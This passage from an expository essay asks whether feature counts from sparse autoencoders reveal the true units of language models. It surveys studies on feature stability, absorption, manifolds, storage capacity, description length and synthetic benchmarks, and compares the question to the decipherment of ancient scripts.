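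Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs describe this region using different sets of directions, much as a position in a city can be given by compass directions or by the angles of its streets. They tested the idea on artificial activations made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. The eighty reappeared in nearly every run. The autoencoders also found the plane, but a feature within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2. Where it does produce them, the number of features in the region is partly arbitrary, because no one set of directions describes the region better than the others.

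With longer training, the share of unstable features fell at first but then stayed at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens. In older autoencoders that use the penalty in the formula above, under 1% of features were unstable, but these autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately.

This kind of check is needed even when features have readable descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Very few of the resulting features were stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score highly. Shi and colleagues report a similar result from another 2026 study, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

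### Absorption and nested dictionaries

In the example of the blue square, the "blue" feature switched off whenever the more specific feature was on. Researchers call this absorption. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words starting with L that may not respond to *lion* because a separate feature for *lion* responds instead. Someone using the general feature to find every word starting with L would miss some without knowing it. Absorption also makes a count harder to interpret, because the entry for "starts with L" stands for "starts with L, apart from the words that have their own features".

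Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to prevent this. They contain several nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself. In the blue-square example, the dictionary of three features would contain a smaller one with only "blue" and "square". Those two features would have to represent a blue square without the third, so "blue" could not switch off.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design that nests the limits on how many features can be active at once. Only 3% of its features were unstable, compared with 10% for the ordinary TopK version, and 72% were stable, compared with 52%. Its reconstructions were slightly worse, accounting for 87.6% of the variation in the activations instead of 89.2%. *C²R* (2026) proposes another change to training, aimed at both splitting and absorption. Such methods may produce better dictionaries, but the analyst still decides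 how many features to allow.

Shi and colleagues group the alternatives to sparse autoencoders into three families. Probes test whether activations contain a property the researcher has named in advance, so the number of probes depends only on how many properties someone thought to look for. Transcoders learn a list of features that predicts the output of part of a network from its input. They reveal more about what the network computes, but the analyst also sets the length of that list. Parameter decomposition divides the network's trained weights into pieces. A count of these pieces would describe the network's mechanisms more than the concepts in its activations, so it would not be a count of features in the same sense.

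### The case for real finer detail

A larger dictionary may divide "San Francisco" into eleven features because the network itself distinguishes eleven things about the city, so splitting is not necessarily a defect. Bricken and colleagues made a similar argument about the separate features they found for *the* in physics and *the* in mathematics. A network that represented "the" and "physics" separately could only add their effects, making all nouns and all physics words more likely. With a feature for the combination, it can predict physics nouns more precisely. In that case the network uses the combination, and a small dictionary that leaves it out is too coarse.

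Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) have since developed the strongest version of this reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a network's activations are sums of atomic features drawn from a fixed but very large set, with only a few present at a time. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for the whole set will still recover the most common atomic features, and a larger one will recover more of them. The features in the smaller dictionary should therefore also appear in larger ones.

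The theory explains why training would not produce combinations like "blue square" by assuming that features combine in varied proportions. If blue is at full strength while square is at 0.4, the activations are (1, 0.4), and no multiple of a combined feature (0.71, 0.71) matches them. The autoencoder would need a second feature to correct the first, so it would use two features either way. If blue and square always occurred at equal strength, the combined feature would match the activations exactly, and nothing in them would show that it had parts. Whether large dictionaries contain real units or convenient combinations therefore depends partly on how freely the strengths of features vary in real text.

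Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard method that does not look for sparse features, mostly found no shared features across collections. The researchers also looked for general and specific features in three hierarchies of places, species and word beginnings. Features at every level were easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries. In some cases a general feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then returned at larger sizes, as the theory predicts.

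These results are hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries only split features into narrower ones. They are much better evidence for a stable core of common features than for the rest of the dictionary. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The other 98% could include rarer atomic features, combinations, and features that would change with another random start. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less across random starts, which suggests that many of these features would change, though better training or a better choice of sparsity might improve the agreement.

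If Peng and colleagues are right, a network has a true number of features, as a script has a sign inventory. But in their theory, a dictionary smaller than that number recovers as many features as the analyst gives it room for, so its size is at best a lower limit. Their largest dictionaries were still recovering more features, so even on this theory the total for these two models is probably above 131,072, and nobody yet knows by how much.

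## Which counts could still constrain what the units of a network are

Dictionary size is weak evidence about a network because the analyst chooses it. Other numbers might be stronger evidence, such as how many features are active on each token, how fast the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, or how many features a layer can represent.

### What a count-based argument needs

Champollion's ratio of 2.9 hieroglyphs per word was evidence because a script with one sign per word would have given a ratio of about one. The ratio also depended on how the priests wrote the decree, not on any choice of Champollion's. Scholars know roughly how far to trust the forty-and-a-hundred rule because they can test it on deciphered scripts. A useful count therefore needs rival hypotheses that predict different numbers, a number the analyst did not choose, and known cases to check the inference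 on. These conditions come from the history of decipherment, and applying them to the published measurements discussed below goes beyond what the papers do.

There are at least three hypotheses about what makes up an activation. It could be one indivisible thing, as Kircher thought a hieroglyph was. It could be a sum of features with one direction each, which is the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. Or it could be a sum of features that each span several dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found examples of such features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). The model's activations for days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curves and surfaces called manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly. An argument by elimination that considered only single-direction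 features would repeat Thompson's mistake of leaving out mixed scripts.

### Features active per token

The counterpart of signs per word is the number of features active on each token. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites an autoencoder for GPT-2 that uses 65 of its 25,000 features on an average token. This ratio is higher than the one Champollion used to refute "one sign, one word", but it is weaker evidence against "one feature, one token" than it seems, because the analyst largely determines it through the sparsity setting. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports autoencoders trained on the same layer with 80 to 320 active features.

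One could instead fix the accuracy and count the fewest active features needed to reach it, but that number depends on the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature has to be active at a time, but the dictionary has 50,257¹²⁸ entries. The hypothesis that one active feature is enough therefore fails only because no dictionary could be that large.

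Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result within their theory of atomic features. If at most *K* of them are active at once and their strengths vary freely enough, no well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than *K* active features, and a dictionary smaller than the true one needs at least 2*K*. Under these assumptions *K* is a property of the network, so an analyst can choose the wrong value. Real dictionaries are only approximate, so the theorem does not give the value of *K* for any actual model.

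In a toy experiment from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the true number of active features was 11. An autoencoder set to use 11 learned the true features exactly. One set to 18 still learned many of them, but in one set to 5, mixing affected every feature. *Position* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which the true number was 8 and recovery was best at that setting.

Wrong settings also leave a trace that an analyst could look for in a real model. Features that mix the same ingredients have correlated directions, so one proposal is to choose the setting that makes the directions closest to perpendicular. Peng and colleagues compared features for different word beginnings in two dictionaries for one of Google's Gemini models. The median cosine similarity was 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 features, which allowed 64 to be active at once, and 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072, which allowed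 128. This comparison cannot separate the effects of size and sparsity. In another test, general features that had been hard to find in mid-sized dictionaries no longer disappeared once those dictionaries also allowed 128 active features. Some of the splitting attributed to dictionary size may therefore come from allowing too few active features.

A good estimate of *K* would meet the condition that the analyst does not choose the number. But like Champollion's ratio, it would rule out only the simplest hypothesis. Sixty active directions could be sixty separate features or twenty features with three dimensions each.

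### Growth with the size of the dictionary

A dictionary's reconstruction error might level off in an informative way, as the number of distinct letters does when a text gets longer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits a formula to autoencoders trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, with dictionary size *n* and *k* active features. Putting *k* = 32 into the published formula gives

error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

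The error is about 0.36 with a million features and 0.30 with 16 million, and it approaches 0.20 as more are added. We can't infer the number of features from this leveling off, because each doubling removes the same 11% of the error above 0.20, and no dictionary size stands out as the point where the features ran out. The 0.20 is the error that remains when only 32 features can be active, however large the dictionary is.

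How fast the error falls as the dictionary grows may be more useful. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted the error curves of 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The speed differed between layers, and the geometry of a layer's activations predicted it better than the layer's depth did. In autoencoders trained on 150 artificial manifolds, the number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell, and the curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. A slow fall could therefore be evidence for many-dimensional features. But only two dictionary sizes were available at every layer, and two points cannot distinguish a slow fall from a fast one that has nearly levelled off.

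Like the error, the number of features in use does not settle what the units of a network are. *ELROND* (2026) studies an image-generating diffusion model and counts how many features are active on at least one of 50,000 inputs for the concept "monster". The last column is calculated from its figures.

| Dictionary size | Features in use | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 49% |
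| 8,192 | 3,151 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 42% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 45% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 41% |

*ELROND* concludes that the extra capacity mostly goes unused, which is true of the largest dictionary, where 86% of the features are never active. But each doubling still increases the number of features in use by more than 40%, with no more sign of a limit than in the Claude dictionaries. The number in use also depends heavily on the training method. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of the features in large TopK dictionaries are dead without special measures, but only 7% of 16 million are dead with them. In a dictionary of that size, a 90% rate would leave 1.6 million features in use, compared with 14.9 million at 7%.

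Manifolds make growth curves even harder to interpret. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, start with features that are simply present or absent. For these, the best dictionary gives each feature one entry, beginning with the most common, so *N* entries represent *N* features. But with a circle, the autoencoder can keep reducing its loss by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own entry. It may do this for a common circle before it gives any entry to a rare feature.

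In their model, the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a manifold with *n* entries is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because so many entries went to a single manifold.

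Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real networks. Autoencoders trained on hollow spheres could use more than 10,000 entries, but real features probably also vary in strength, which fills in the sphere. With such variation added, the autoencoders used only about two entries per dimension, one for each direction along it. In Gemma dictionaries, few features had the nearly identical neighbours that fine division would produce. The researchers also estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features are active in two of these dictionaries. But in their formula the slope of the frequencies is −(1+α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative. Their model excludes negative values, so the estimate is no reason to expect the bad outcome.

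Bhalla and colleagues' tests on artificial manifolds suggest that the number of entries per manifold also depends on sparsity. The manifolds stayed the same while the number of active features varied. With few active features, the autoencoder split manifolds among unrelated groups of entries. With about four, it covered each manifold with a compact group of entries, and with more, it added redundant entries.

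### How many features could fit

If a layer could store only a few thousand features, that limit alone would rule out some hypotheses. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, start from a classical result about recovering sparse signals. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough to store them all and recover the active ones. Recovery that tolerates some noise also requires about that many.

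The result leaves out a constant factor, here called *C*. Solving d = C k ln(m/k) for *m* gives

m = k e^(d/(Ck))

The table applies this to a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features. Garg and colleagues do not make this calculation, and the values of *C* are only illustrative.

| Constant *C* | Limit on the number of features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2 | 80 billion |
| 4 | 2.8 million |

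The limit changes by a factor of more than ten trillion as *C* goes from 1 to 4. It is just as sensitive to *k*, which analysts do not know either. With *C* at 2, reducing *k* from 100 to 50 raises the limit from 80 billion to 3 × 10¹⁹. Features for single words, for whole concepts and for many of their combinations would all fit under most of these limits, so analysts cannot use storage capacity to tell which of these the network's units are.

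Later layers also have to use the stored features. The simplest way to read a feature is to take a weighted sum of the activations. Garg and colleagues prove that this requires many more dimensions, on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) for k active features out of m. For 100 active features out of 20 million, that is about 26,500 dimensions, far above 4,096, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

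The theorem covers the worst case, because it requires every reading to be accurate for every possible set of 100 active features, including sets whose interference all pushes in the same direction. In ordinary text, much of the interference would cancel. If the features have random directions and equal strength, 100 active features disturb the reading of another by about √(100/4,096), or 16% of its strength, however many inactive features there are. A network that only needs accurate readings on typical text could therefore hold more features than the theorem allows.

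A tighter limit applies to features that a network computes from other features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction in which one layer computes many more combinations, such as "blue and square", than it has neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that the number of combinations is limited. A layer of *n* neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the weights together hold on the order of n² bits, and specifying a list of *m* combinations takes about m log m bits. The layer can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons that is about 2 million, again ignoring constants.

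That number rules out computing a separate feature for every pair of 10,000 basic concepts in one such layer, since this would take 50 million features. Zoëga's argument about hieroglyphs had the same form. But nobody seriously proposes a feature for every pair, and a whole model has far more weights than one layer. By the same arithmetic, a model with 8 billion weights could compute roughly 300 million features, even at one bit per weight.

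Even combined with the results of Peng and colleagues, this ceiling leaves open what the units are. Their theory implies more than 131,072 features in a model with 4,096 dimensions, which would place the total between 131,072 and 2 million. That range is wide enough to fit single directions, manifolds or combinations. The lower bound also assumes that atomic features exist, and the upper bound ignores constants and all but one layer.

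### Choosing a size by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a criterion that does favour a particular dictionary size. They treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else, and prefer the one that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. If *L₀* features are active on average, each strength takes *B* bits and the dictionary has *D* entries, then

bits per token ≈ L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

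The second term is the number of bits needed to indicate which entry is active. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, with *B* at 7, the formula gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations directly would take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits, although this comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, which loses 7% of the variation. For the dictionary with an entry for every text, the paper gives 13,993 bits, but it seems to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. Its own formula gives 7 + 1,999, or 2,006 bits, which is still more than the GPT-2 autoencoder needs, but by a much smaller margin.

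Under this criterion, a larger dictionary must save more bits than it adds. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit per active feature, or 65 bits per token, so it is worthwhile only if the new entries reduce the number of active features from 65 to about 62.

The criterion can also determine whether "blue square" deserves its own entry. Suppose that blue things and square things each appear in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. By the method of Ayonrinde and colleagues, it takes 0.94 bits per input to indicate which features are present with the two entries "blue" and "square", and slightly more, 0.95 bits, with the three entries "blue only", "square only" and "blue square". If nine-tenths of blue things are square, the two entries still take 0.94 bits but the three take only 0.60, so the combined entry is worth having. The combined entry would come out ahead in both cases if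 we counted only active features.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, with the same reconstruction error, on images of handwritten digits. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes. Larger dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits, and smaller ones had features like isolated dots. The paper also cites earlier experiments at Anthropic on artificial data, in which a related measure, entropy, changed direction at the dictionary size that matched the true number of features. Of the candidates, this comes closest to a sign count, because the best size depends on the data and researchers have checked the method on a known case.

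The result still depends on how much error the analyst accepts and which code they choose. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a code can be shorter if it includes "bird" only after "animal".

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare different kinds of unit in DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and makes the choice of how much error to allow less arbitrary. The researchers degraded the activations until performance suffered, and found that classification could tolerate losing about 20% of the variation. At that level of error, features with two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size tested. Even when features were allowed 16 dimensions each, they used only about three on average.

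This is good evidence for many-dimensional units in an image model, but some of the advantage may come from how the code records which features are active. Indicating which 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional features are active takes about 78 bits, while indicating which 30 of 3,000 single directions are active takes about 239 if every set of 30 is equally likely. But three directions that describe one concept will often be active together, and a better code could use that to narrow the gap.

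*Structuring Sparsity* also shows how much a count can depend on the kind of unit counted. InceptionV1, an older image model, has a family of neurons that detect curves. Single neurons and ordinary autoencoder features each respond to a narrow range of angles, so it takes many of them to cover the full circle. One many-dimensional feature covers every angle, so the number of curve features falls from many to one even though the network hasn't changed.

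### Tests with known features and random networks

Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so researchers make artificial activations from features they have chosen themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three reconstructed about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them closely matched only three. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A dictionary can therefore have the right number of entries and reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features.

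*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form hierarchies, and some tend to occur together. The autoencoders had only 4,096 entries, because dictionaries for real language models are probably also too small. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88 on a scale where 1 means detecting every occurrence of its features with no false alarms. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract. The type of autoencoder that reconstructed the activations best was poor at finding the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same features to check whether common quality scores correspond to true quality.

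Korznikov and colleagues set the autoencoder's dictionary to the true number of features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made theirs smaller. Their experiments measure how well autoencoders find features, which matters for any count, but they don't test whether autoencoders can determine how many features there are. Such a test would have to be set up without using the true number.

Networks with random weights can serve as another check, as Scottish coats of arms did for the Indus signs. A measure that gives the same result for random and trained networks is not evidence of learned units. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings autoencoders scored similarly on the two kinds of network, both for reconstruction and for how well automatic descriptions fitted the features.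 Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the directions of the autoencoder itself close to their random starting values. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training.

*SAEBench* (2025) reports a clearer difference on tests that use labelled concepts. Autoencoders for a trained model did much better on most of these tests than autoencoders for a random one, though only slightly better on automatic descriptions. Part of the difference comes from the models themselves, since simple classifiers reached 94% accuracy on the trained model's activations and 84% on the random model's. The 84% shows that a random network preserves much of the information in its input, which helps to explain why autoencoders find readable features there, since they can pick up patterns that belong to the text.

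The number of features that reappear when researchers repeat the training does better on this check, since Gerasimov and colleagues found very few such features in their random copy of GPT-2. Some features even reappear in different models. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 features for two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. About 11,000 features matched when the threshold for the correlation between their activations was 0.7, and 27,000 when it was 0.5. The analyst still chooses the threshold, but has much less control over the number of matches than over dictionary size.

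To test whether such a count gives the true number of features, one researcher could make artificial activations and keep the number secret. Another would train dictionaries of many sizes on them, several times each, and record where the number of recurring features stopped growing, if it did. If it stopped near the true total, both for single directions and for manifolds, a plateau in a real language model would be good evidence of how many units it has.
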